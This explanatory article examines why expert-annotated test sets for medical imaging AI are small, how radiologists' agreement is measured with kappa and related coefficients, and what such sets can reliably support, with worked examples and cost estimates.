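# Small radiologist-annotated test sets in medical AI: why they are small, how far radiologists agree, and what such sets can support

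## How do radiologists' annotations enter the test of a medical AI?

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a CT scan, to detect disease, outline a tumour, or write a full report. To test a program, researchers run it on a test set, a collection of cases kept out of its training, and compare its output with a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct for each case. A case is one patient's examination. Very often the reference standard comes from radiologists, the physicians who specialise in interpreting such images. One radiologist's interpretation of one case is called a read. Reads take expert time, so many test sets hold only tens or hundreds of cases. A score based on so few patients and the opinions of a handful of experts can be much less certain than it looks in print.

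### From X-ray to score

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. It can be life-threatening, and on an X-ray it may show only as a faint line. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, tested a commercial program that looks for it, using 125 X-rays from one hospital in Taiwan. They chose the X-rays by searching the hospital's reports for "pneumothorax" and "skin fold" rather than at random, because they wanted enough positive cases and plenty of skin folds, which can mimic the edge of a collapsed lung. They left out patients with uncertain records or no follow-up X-rays.

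A thoracic radiologist with 25 years of experience then decided for each case whether the lung had collapsed, drawing on the patient's other X-rays, any CT scan and the chart. These judgments were the reference standard, with 52 cases of a collapsed lung and 73 without. The program gave each X-ray a likelihood of collapse between 1% and 100%. Comparing those likelihoods with the radiologist's answers gave the main result, an AUC of 0.965, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Prevalence, the share of cases with the finding, was 42% in this set. Ho and colleagues warn that results may differ in an ordinary screening population.

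Eighteen people also read the 125 X-rays. Three were board-certified radiologists, and the rest were junior doctors and radiographers, the staff who take the images. Ho and colleagues scored these reads against the same reference standard as the program, and did not use them to set that standard. The three radiologists together reached an AUC of 0.908.

Radiologists can set the reference standard in a study or be tested themselves. Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, used them in both roles. Seventeen radiologists labelled 20,000 chest X-ray cases, with three radiologists per case. The reference standard was the majority label, meaning the answer that at least two of the three gave. In a separate experiment, 24 physicians, six of them radiologists, read 238 cases with and without the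 program's help. Adjudication is the other common way to combine opinions. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists label 650 X-rays independently and a senior colleague settle their disagreements.

Test scores are inflated when the radiologists or AI being tested also help set the correct answers. A 2025 commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticised a study of animal X-rays in which the "correct" answer was the median opinion of the participating radiologists and the AI under test. Each participant therefore got some credit for agreeing with itself, and this credit was not small because there were on average fewer than six radiologists per case.

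### What radiologists record

The quickest annotation is a yes/no answer to a question such as whether a lung has collapsed. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, radiologists working without AI help took a median of 69.5 seconds per case to answer eight yes/no questions and give a confidence score for each. Yes/no labels are used to calculate sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and AUC.

An outline takes much longer. The radiologist traces the border of a structure, which marks every pixel as inside or outside it. The usual score, Dice, measures how much two outlines overlap. In *Innovative Quantitative Analysis for Disease Progression Assessment in Familial Cerebral Cavernous Malformations* (2024), a study of blood-vessel lesions in the brain, clinicians took about 96 minutes to trace the lesions on 50 images, compared with 25 minutes to draw boxes around them. Whole scans take longer.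 In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* (2026), outlining ten organs by hand before radiotherapy took about 21 minutes per patient. The best-known public set of outlines for collapsed lung, SIIM–ACR, is unusually large for this kind of work, with 12,047 X-rays, of which the organisers held back 3,205 for testing, according to the overview *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026).

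Graded ratings let a radiologist express degree. The readers in the Taiwanese study marked each X-ray from 0 (definitely no collapsed lung) to 4 (definitely yes), which allowed researchers to compute an AUC for the readers as well as for the program. Researchers also use grades to judge AI-written reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), two senior radiologists and one trainee gave each report a 1 if it contained a clinically significant error, a 2 if it contained only insignificant ones and a 3 if it was acceptable as it stood. They did not know whether a human or the AI had written it. Three evaluations of each report across 561 studies produced 1,683 evaluations of the AI's reports and 1,683 of the originals. The score is the share of reports at each grade.

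Counting errors is the most laborious way to judge a written report. In *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists compared 200 candidate reports, four for each of 50 studies, with the original reports. They counted each candidate's significant and insignificant errors in six categories, including false findings, omissions, wrong locations and wrong severities. Researchers mostly use such counts to check whether an automatic scoring method ranks reports as radiologists would.

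Whether an error is clinically significant is a matter of opinion. For *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 300 CT reports and meant every one to be clinically significant. Two radiologists read each report without knowing what the team had planted. They logged 1,582 errors over the 600 reads and rated only 29% of them significant.

### The basic scores

Suppose a test set holds 100 chest X-rays, 20 with a collapsed lung according to the reference standard and 80 without. The program gives each X-ray a score and flags those that score above a threshold its makers have chosen.

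| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Program does not flag | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the program flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right, here 88 of 100 (16 plus 72), or 88%. Accuracy is the easiest of the three to misread because it depends on prevalence. On these 100 cases, a program that never flagged anything would miss every collapsed lung and still be 80% accurate.

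Sensitivity and specificity also change with the threshold. At a lower threshold, the program catches more collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the program gives the positive case the higher number, with a tie counting as half. The 20 positive and 80 negative cases make 1,600 pairs, so if the positive case has the higher number in 1,472 of them, the AUC is 0.92. The AUC of 0.965 in the Taiwanese study means the program ranked the positive case higher in roughly 3,660 of 3,796 pairs. A hospital can't tell from the AUC how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the threshold it sets.

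Dice compares outlines, so researchers calculate it for one case in the table at a time and then average over the cases. It is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the radiologist's outline covers 8,000 pixels, the program's covers 10,000, and they share 7,200, Dice is 14,400 / 18,000, or 0.80. Counting correct pixels instead would be useless because the findings are so small. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the median outline in the SIIM–ACR set covers 0.8% of the image, so a program that outlined nothing would get more than 99% of the pixels right on a typical positive case.

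Healthy X-rays can inflate an average Dice score. The best entry in the SIIM–ACR competition scored 0.87, but *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* (2023) points out that healthy X-rays raised this average, because each one that a program correctly left blank counted as 1.0. About 22% of the X-rays in the set are positive, so a program that left every image blank would average 0.78.

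### When something other than a radiologist can supply the answer

Some diagnoses can be checked against evidence outside the image. A biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer, and a laboratory culture can confirm tuberculosis. The primer *Deep learning workflow in radiology* (2020) lists tissue examination, follow-up, a different kind of scan and the patient's eventual outcome as possible reference standards. How often researchers use them varies by field. Half of the 186 cancer-imaging studies in the review *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* (2021) relied on tissue, follow-up or definitive imaging. In dentistry, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026) found that 33 of 44 studies of inflammation at the root of a tooth took the answer from an expert who looked at the same image as the AI. A score from such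 a study measures agreement with the expert, and may measure detection of disease only to the extent that the expert was right.

For collapsed lung, the outside check is CT, which shows trapped air far more reliably than an X-ray does. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, used CT to check a program's readings of X-rays from emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs. They counted each side of the chest separately. The program found 76 of 114 collapsed lungs, and its sensitivity was 61.0% after adjusting for patients who contributed more than one collapsed lung. Using CT as the reference standard narrows the choice of patients, because only people whose doctors had already ordered a CT can enter the set.

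Even a physical check can be unreliable. Surgery is the traditional reference for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the womb's lining grows elsewhere, yet *The problem with the 'truth'* (2026) stresses that surgery and tissue examination have known limits. For many other findings, no outside check exists in practice, so expert opinion is the only reference available. No laboratory test can determine whether a faint haze on an X-ray deserves a mention, exactly where the edge of a blurred lesion lies, or whether an omission from a report would have mattered to the patient's doctor.

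### Sampling error and label error

A measured score can be wrong because of sampling error or label error. Sampling error comes from having few cases. The 20 positive cases in the table are only a sample of the patients the program might be used on, and another 20 might have been easier or harder. Each positive case changes sensitivity by five percentage points. Label error comes from the reference standard. The expert may have missed something, or the experts may have disagreed and the label records whichever view prevailed.

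Researchers express sampling error with a confidence interval, a range around the measured score. If they repeatedly drew test sets from the same patient population and calculated an interval from each, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true score. That percentage describes the procedure, and nobody can tell from a single interval whether it contains the true score. With small test sets, some procedures produce intervals that contain the true score less often than the stated percentage.

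More cases narrow the interval, but slowly. Its width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*), so halving it takes four times as many cases. Nakamura and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 61.0% on 114 collapsed lungs, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 70.4%. Anderson and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 90.8% on 20,000 cases, pooling eight categories of abnormality, with an interval from 90.5% to 91.1%.

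The second interval shows almost no sampling error, but Anderson and colleagues concede that the figure may be too high. Two radiologists could see the same abnormality but assign it to different categories. Neither category would then have a majority, so the case would count as normal in both, and missing the abnormality would not lower the program's score. Adding twenty thousand more cases labeled by the same procedure would not fix this problem.

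A made-up example based on the Japanese study shows how large the effect could get. Nakamura and colleagues also asked experienced intensive-care specialists to read the X-rays, and they caught 65.6% of the collapsed lungs that CT had confirmed. (They were not radiologists, and X-rays of patients lying down are hard to read.) In a test set of 100 such X-rays with 20 collapsed lungs, these specialists would recognise about 13. If their reads were the reference standard, and ignoring their false alarms, a program that flagged the same 13 would have a sensitivity of 100% against the specialists and 65% against CT. A better program that found three more collapsed lungs would have those three counted as false alarms. With 10,000 X-rays, the specialists would recognise about 1,300 of 2,000 collapsed lungs, and the weaker program would still score 100%, with a very narrow confidence interval, although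 its sensitivity against CT would still be about 65%.

Label errors can lower a program's score as well as raise it. If the expert marks a healthy lung as collapsed, a program that correctly reports no collapse loses a point. Label errors can also affect some groups of patients more than others. *TRIAGE* (2026) warns that where doctors have habitually underdiagnosed a group, a model that copies the habit will look accurate for that group. Without an outside check, it is often impossible to tell which label is wrong. Researchers can still measure how often experts agree, and how much the score changes when they change the rule for turning experts' readings into reference answers. *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance* (2024) used four such rules, from strict to sensitive, to build four reference standards from radiologists' readings.

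An ordinary confidence interval does not account for errors in the labels, because the calculation treats every label as correct. Having more radiologists label each case can correct one person's slip, since two colleagues can outvote that person, but it cannot correct a mistake they would all make, such as missing air that the X-ray does not show.

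## Why are expert-annotated test sets so small?

The radiologist time needed to label a test set is the number of cases times the reads per case times the minutes per read. With fewer reads per case, each label relies on fewer opinions, and shorter reads require a simpler question. Researchers who want to save time without doing either have to use fewer cases.

### What the reading costs

Reading times depend heavily on the kind of image. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, radiologists took about 70 seconds to read each chest X-ray. Mansuri (2025), in *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents*, recorded a median of 352 seconds for fully qualified radiologists checking CT scans for blood clots in the lungs without AI. The 144 radiologists surveyed by Kwee, Amasha and Kwee (2024), in *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, put a shoulder MRI at 10 minutes.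 At Erasmus Medical Center, the median chest CT took 21.3 minutes to report before the hospital introduced an AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*.

American radiologists earn a mean of $172.99 an hour, as Becker's Hospital Review reports from federal wage data. With three reads per case, the bill looks like this:

| | Minutes per read | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
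| Chest X-ray, eight yes/no questions | 1.2 | 6 hours, $1,000 | 58 hours, $10,000 |
| CT for lung clots | 5.9 | 29 hours, $5,100 | 293 hours, $51,000 |
| Shoulder MRI | 10 | 50 hours, $8,600 | 500 hours, $86,000 |
| Chest CT | 21.3 | 107 hours, $18,000 | 1,065 hours, $184,000 |

These times are not fully comparable. The three longer ones describe ordinary clinical work, which usually includes writing a report. Saying only whether a clot is present may take a radiologist less time, while tracing its outline will probably take more. The dollar figures cover only wages and leave out annotation software, reader training and any extra expert who settles disagreements.

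Companies that recruit radiologists for AI training often pay less than radiologists' average wage. Outlier's January 2026 advertisement, *Radiologists Needed for AI Training*, offered up to $120 an hour and was also open to doctors in training and radiology assistants. Mercor's *Domain Expert* listing offered $100 to $130 for people with radiology experience. A radiologist who could work a clinical shift at the average wage would earn less by taking either job.

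Having one radiologist read each case instead of three would cut the cost by two-thirds, and 300 reads would cover 300 cases instead of 100. But any mistake that radiologist made would be recorded as the correct answer. Alternatively, two radiologists can read each case, with a third deciding when they disagree. If they disagree on one case in five, this takes an average of 2.2 reads per case.

### Who has the time

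Even with money to pay for reads, a project may not find radiologists who are free to do them. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a shortfall of 2,313 full-time posts. The number of consultants grew by 4.3% in a year, while complex imaging such as CT and MRI grew by 9% in England. Hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outside companies, overtime schemes and temporary doctors to keep up with the scans. Three-quarters of departments now use AI, but nearly three-quarters of those using it to help interpret images say it has had no effect on their workload.

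The average UK consultant radiologist spends 48% of the working week reporting scans and another 16% in meetings with other specialists about patients. The Royal College of Radiologists' breakdown has no separate category for research. A department whose consultants work to this schedule will not readily release them to label a test set. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed only 200 of 5,042 scans at a London hospital trust because of a lack of staff and funding.

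The United States has a similar problem, though people disagree about how bad it is. The number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022 (Radiology Business, *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*). Their case loads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which also describes a former emergency radiologist who read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. At that rate, reading each case in a 100-case test set three times would take about two night shifts. The wait between a scan and its interpretation grew by 60% in 2023 and by another 27% in 2024 (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

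In 2026 the Harvard economist David Cutler and his co-authors argued that falling use of imaging had let the country meet demand without more radiologists. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body that works with the American College of Radiology, replied that their argument relied on data from 2003 to 2016 and that CT and MRI use had grown substantially since (Gonzalez, 2026, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*). The institute has more recent data, but it is close to the profession and the figures on waiting times are its own, so some caution about the size of the shortage is reasonable. The American College of Radiology itself expects the gap between supply and demand to stay roughly the same if nobody acts.

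Many test sets also need a particular kind of radiologist. A specialist in the digestive system probably cannot fully stand in for a specialist in the brain. The American College of Radiology found that US subspecialists are 37% more likely than generalists to leave the workforce. The number of US radiologists who mainly treat children fell from 2,190 in 2016 to 2,032 in 2023, while the profession as a whole grew. One UK department head told the Royal College of Radiologists that the department had one musculoskeletal radiologist for 22 orthopaedic surgeons. Anyone who wanted expert-labelled joint MRIs from that hospital would need time from a radiologist who already serves all 22 surgeons.

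### Rare findings

Suppose a researcher wants 50 positive cases of a finding with a prevalence of 1%. They would need to sample about 5,000 cases at random, or about 6,200 to be 95% sure of getting at least 50. At the pace in the table, 5,000 chest X-rays with three reads each would take about 290 hours, nearly all of it spent on patients who do not have the finding. The same number of chest CT reads would take 5,325 hours, more than two and a half years of 40-hour weeks for one radiologist.

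Researchers reduce the number of reads needed by enriching the test set with positive cases. They look for likely positives first, often by searching the written reports, and then add a manageable number of negatives. If three people each read fifty positives and fifty negatives, the total is 300 reads. For chest X-rays, that is an afternoon's work per reader if they can keep a steady pace.

The drawback is that the mix of cases no longer resembles what a hospital sees, so a program's flags can be right far more often on the test set than in practice. Take a program with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. On the enriched set it flags 45 of the 50 positive cases and 5 of the 50 negative ones, so 90% of its flags are right. On 5,000 random cases it flags 45 of 50 positives and 495 of 4,950 negatives, so only 8% of its flags are right.

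Anyone who knows the true prevalence can correct for that with simple arithmetic. Correcting for how researchers found the cases is harder. A search of old reports finds only what the original radiologist noticed and wrote down, so the set excludes subtle cases the radiologist missed, and measured sensitivity may be too high. The choice of negatives can instead make results look worse. For instance, the skin folds that Ho and colleagues sought out would tend to make measured specificity lower than it would be on ordinary patients.

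### From 13,735 X-rays to 200

In January 2026 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released REVEAL-CXR, a set of 200 chest X-ray cases for testing AI models that can interpret images. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) report starting with 13,735 previously unreleased cases from a registry of examinations and their reports, with patients' identities removed.

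The team first used two language models to narrow down the cases. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from each written report, and Phi-4-Reasoning matched them to 12 labels that a committee had chosen, including collapsed lung, lung nodule and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The team then drew 1,000 cases, each from a different patient. Every case had at least one suggested label, and 700 had two or more.

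Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions in four countries checked the suggestions, and three of them read each case independently. They saw the X-ray and the suggested labels, but not the original report, and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". Each radiologist chose how many cases to read, up to 300. Three reached the limit, the least active read 34, and together they made 3,000 reads.

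Only 381 cases received "Agree All" from at least two of their three readers. The team kept all 123 of these that showed any of nine less common findings, and added the 77 of the rest with the most findings. It randomly divided each group between a public set of 100 cases and a set of 100 that only the RSNA can use to test models. Radiologists had made 15 reads for every case in the final 200, counting their reads of the cases that were left out.

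Hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, and enlarged lymph nodes each still appear in fewer than ten cases. When a finding has nine positive cases, each one a model misses lowers its sensitivity by 11 percentage points. Both findings were already scarce among the 1,000 cases the radiologists read, with a prevalence of 1.7% for hiatal hernia and 1.3% for enlarged lymph nodes. The most common finding, airspace opacity (a pale patch where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces), had a prevalence of 84.6%.

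Enrichment also left the set with no normal X-rays, because every case has between one and four of the 12 findings. Researchers can use it to check whether a model wrongly reports a collapsed lung in a patient with some other problem, but not to learn how often the model wrongly reports a problem in a healthy person.

The set could have been somewhat larger. The team dropped 619 cases because at least two radiologists had found something to correct in the suggested labels, but many of those cases could have been kept. Notes about corrections were optional, but where they were good enough, the team could work out which findings most of the readers accepted. It did this for 681 cases and used the resulting lists to measure agreement, but built the benchmark only from the 381 that remained. It then left out 181 of those, all showing only common findings. Wei and colleagues accept the modest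 size because they think rare conditions and patients with several problems are the most useful for evaluating a model. That is a reasonable choice, but the team could have built a larger set with the same rare cases without any extra reads.

### Private images and labels that don't transfer

Privacy rules and commercial interests make it hard for hospitals and companies to pool their labelled images, so each new evaluation has to start from scratch. For the London audit, Ambrogio and colleagues held the anonymised scans on a research platform behind the hospital's firewall, where only the study's scientific lead could access them. They sent the scans to the AI software in the cloud under a data processing agreement with its maker, and deleted them from the platform afterwards. Imagen Technologies, whose program Anderson and colleagues tested, does not make its test X-rays public.

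Public image collections don't always remove the need for expert annotation, because their labels may not match what a study needs to test. Anderson and colleagues also wanted to test their program on ChestX-ray8, a public collection of more than 100,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Its labels, which software had extracted from written reports, did not correspond to the program's eight categories. The team therefore drew 1,000 cases at random, removed 78 unsuitable for the program, and used new labels from three radiologists for each of the other 922, a total of 2,766 reads.

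They had the same difficulty with their own set. A "yes" under the heading "pleura", the lining of the lungs, could mean that the radiologist saw either fluid or a thickened lining. To measure how well the program detected particular abnormalities, the team had to ask radiologists to re-examine 400 to 800 positive cases in each category and name what they saw.

### How much of this is unavoidable?

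The same company produced one of the largest expert-labelled evaluations of its kind. Anderson and colleagues drew its 20,000 test X-rays at random from 12 US hospitals and healthcare centres. At 70 seconds per read, reading each X-ray three times would take about 1,170 hours and cost $200,000 in wages. The true cost was probably higher, since the radiologists also marked where each abnormality was. The sample was large enough that, without enrichment, even the rarest of the eight categories had at least 600 positive cases.

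The company had a product to sell, and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared it. Most academic groups have no such reason to spend $200,000 on a test set. Even this company had radiologists make about 775,000 reads of the cases used to develop the program, roughly 13 times as many as for the 20,000-case test. This makes sense because more training labels can improve a product, while more test labels only make its score more certain, and that score might turn out to be worse.

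Anderson and colleagues say they would need a sample larger than their 20,000 cases to study the less common conditions within the eight broad categories.

A small set can also be a sensible choice. The same team settled on 238 cases for its experiment with physicians after calculating that, with 24 readers, this number would very probably be enough to detect an improvement of the size it was looking for. Every physician read each case both with and without the program, so one more case would have required 48 more reads.

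For some questions, researchers don't need new reads from radiologists. Cancer screening programmes can use medical records to see which patients were later diagnosed with cancer, and those records can serve as the reference standard for many thousands of cases. However, researchers may have to wait years for the cancers to be diagnosed, and the records can't provide a reference standard for findings that never lead to a diagnosis.

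A tiny test set is hard to justify by cost or radiologists' time when the task is answering yes/no questions about common findings on chest X-rays. Three reads of 1,000 cases cost about $10,000 in wages. REVEAL-CXR also used 3,000 reads, which at 70 seconds each would have taken its 17 radiologists about three and a half hours per person. A funded team that stops at 100 cases has mostly chosen to spend its money on something else, and little discourages that choice when a study of 125 X-rays, like the one by Ho and colleagues, can be published.

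The argument that small test sets are unavoidable is stronger for CT scans and detailed outlines, where annotating 1,000 cases could take half a year or more of a scarce specialist's working time. It is strongest for rare diseases. If a hospital sees a condition 20 times a year, collecting 50 positive cases means searching two and a half years of records or persuading other hospitals to share theirs, no matter how much money is available to pay radiologists.

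## How far do radiologists agree, and how is agreement measured?

Researchers pay for three reads per case because radiologists looking at the same image often disagree. The most common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, depends on more than how often they disagree. It can be 0.80 for one pair of radiologists and 0.44 for another, even when both pairs disagree on 10 cases in 100.

### Raw agreement and kappa

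Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two radiologists give the same answer. It can be high even if neither of them looks at the images. Suppose each radiologist calls a random 10% of cases positive. Both will call 81% of cases negative (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% positive (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on 82%.

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to remove this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

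The chance term depends on how often each reader says "present", as in the calculation above. Kappa is 1 when the readers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Here are two made-up sets of 100 cases, each read by radiologists A and B:

| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both say present | 45 | 5 |
| Only A says present | 5 | 5 |
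| Only B says present | 5 | 5 |
| Both say absent | 45 | 85 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

For the common finding, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.80. For the rare finding, it is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. The radiologists disagree equally often in both sets, and kappa differs only because one finding is more common than the other, which is known as the prevalence effect.

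Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give a real example from veterinary medicine in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided which dogs had a defect too severe for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 (88%), but kappa was only 0.18. When the team altered the data to make passes and fails about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

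When kappa is low despite high overall agreement, the low value reflects real disagreement about which cases are positive. One specialist failed seven dogs and the other failed two, but only one dog failed with both. In the rare-finding example, at least one radiologist marked 15 cases as positive, and they agreed on just five of those. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* describes long-standing unhappiness with such low values. They don't mean that kappa is broken, but kappa can't be compared between studies in which the finding is common and studies in which it is rare.

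### The dispute over remedies

Statisticians have proposed several replacements. Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is twice the raw agreement minus 1, which is equivalent to fixing chance agreement at 50%. It is 0.80 for both examples. PABAK only puts raw agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information to the 90% figure.

The statistician Kilem Gwet developed AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. He assumed that readers are sure of some cases and toss a coin for the others. The share of cases decided this way is unknown, so he estimated it from how evenly the answers divide between "present" and "absent". If the two readers call a share π of cases positive on average, the chance term is 2π(1 − π), which is 0.50 for the common finding and 0.18 for the rare one. With raw agreement at 90% for both findings, AC1 is 0.80 for the common one and 0.88 for the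 rare one. AC1 therefore rises as the finding gets rarer, while kappa falls.

Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients and came out in favour of AC1. Gwet was a member of the team. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two independent readers would be expected to disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. They support this with an extreme case. Adapted to a rare finding, it has two radiologists who each mark 10 of 100 cases as positive and never mark the same one:

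| | Common finding | Rare finding | Rare finding, no shared positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Positive agreement | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Negative agreement | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Two radiologists who each call 10% of cases positive agree least when they share no positives, yet AC1 is still 0.76. The B-statistic has the same weakness. It is 0.78 in that case, compared with 0.88 for the rare finding. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares several coefficients on 14 invented tables and recommends the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised, as the remedy. Shankar and Bangdiwala consider it a strength that AC1 and the B-statistic stay close to raw agreement in lopsided tables.

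Whether that is a strength depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how often two radiologists will give a patient the same answer can use raw agreement and hardly needs a coefficient. Someone building a test set needs to know whether the radiologists pick out the same positive cases, because those cases determine the measured sensitivity. AC1 is a poor choice for that purpose whenever the finding is rare.

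Positive and negative agreement, the last two rows of the table, are easier to interpret. Positive agreement is the chance that, when one radiologist marks a case as positive, the other does too. It equals twice the number of shared positives divided by the two radiologists' total positive calls. For the rare finding that is 10 / 20, or 0.50. Negative agreement is the same calculation for "absent" calls. Among the dogs, agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on fails, which explains the kappa of 0.18 better than any adjustment could. Kowalska and colleagues recommend using such figures to supplement kappa, not replace it. Better still, researchers can publish the four counts so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

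### More readers, grades, measurements and outlines

Cohen's kappa covers two readers who sort cases into categories. Other data need other coefficients. Most of this table follows Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*:

| Data | Common choice | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, two readers | Cohen's kappa | Falls when a finding is rare |
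| Categories, three or more readers | Fleiss' kappa | Needs the same number of reads for every case |
| Any type, some reads missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Doesn't separate a reader's steady bias from random error |
| Ordered grades, two readers | Weighted kappa | Depends on the chosen weights |
| Measurements, such as a diameter | Intraclass correlation | Has several versions that give different results |
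| Outlines | Pairwise Dice | Tends to be lower for small structures |

Fleiss' kappa starts from the share of reader pairs who agree on each case. If three radiologists all say "present", all three pairs agree and the case counts as 1. If they split two to one, one pair in three agrees and the case counts as 1/3. The average over all cases then goes into the same formula as before. Prevalence still affects the result. *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises researchers to check each category separately, because an overall figure can hide a category with poor agreement.

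Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It suits projects in which people read different numbers of cases, and it can weight each disagreement by how far apart the two grades are.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. How much credit to give is a judgment, and it can change the result a great deal. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) uses data from two neurologists who sorted the records of 149 patients into certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same grade for 64 patients and neighbouring grades for another 64. Kappa for these data is 0.21 without weighting, 0.38 if the penalty for disagreement grows in proportion to the distance between grades, and 0.52 if it grows with the square of the distance.

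The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in measurements that comes from real differences between cases, with the rest due to the readers. If one radiologist's tumour diameters are always 2 mm larger than a colleague's, the version that measures consistency equals 1, but the version that measures absolute agreement is lower. Geijer and colleagues repeat the advice to use at least 30 varied cases and three readers, and insist that researchers state which version they used.

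Researchers usually measure agreement on outlines by calculating Dice for every pair of readers and averaging the results. Dice uses the same formula as positive agreement, with pixels in place of cases. In *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Medical Image Segmentation*, Yang, Zamzmi and colleagues (2022) instead extended Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa to outlines by treating each pixel as a separate yes/no question. They calculated kappa for each image and averaged over the set, using chest X-rays from 336 tuberculosis patients and cervix images from 30 patients.

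Dice and kappa are almost equal for small findings. Suppose two radiologists each mark a 1,000-pixel region on a million-pixel image, and the regions share 800 pixels. Raw agreement is 99.96%, while Dice and kappa are both 0.80.

Neither number can be compared between large and small structures. If two radiologists draw circles around the same centre, one with a radius a pixel longer than the other, the Dice score depends on the size of the circles. It is 0.98 when the smaller circle has a radius of 50 pixels, but 0.82 when that radius is five. An average Dice of 0.82 between readers might therefore mean excellent agreement about tiny lesions or rather careless tracing of large ones.

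### Uncertainty in kappa itself

A coefficient from 100 cases is an estimate, just like a program's sensitivity. A simple approximation to the standard error of Cohen's kappa, its typical sampling error, is

√[observed × (1 − observed) / number of cases] / (1 − chance)

This formula gives a standard error of 0.06 for the common finding, so the 95% interval (kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.68 to 0.92. For the rare finding, the standard error is 0.17 and the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.77. A fuller formula narrows the rare finding's interval only slightly, to about 0.16 to 0.73.

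The interval is so wide because the kappa estimate depends on a few positive cases. If one radiologist had changed a single answer, leaving four shared positives instead of five, kappa would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.36. The same change in the common-finding example would have moved kappa from 0.80 to 0.78.

Turning the formula round gives the number of cases needed for a chosen margin:

cases = (1.96 / margin)² × observed × (1 − observed) / (1 − chance)²

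To estimate kappa to within ±0.10, researchers would need about 140 cases for a common finding and about 1,070 for a rare one. If the cases were chest CTs that took 21.3 minutes each to read, reading all 1,070 twice would take radiologists about 760 hours. Enriching the sample with positive cases reduces the number needed, but the resulting kappa then describes the enriched sample.

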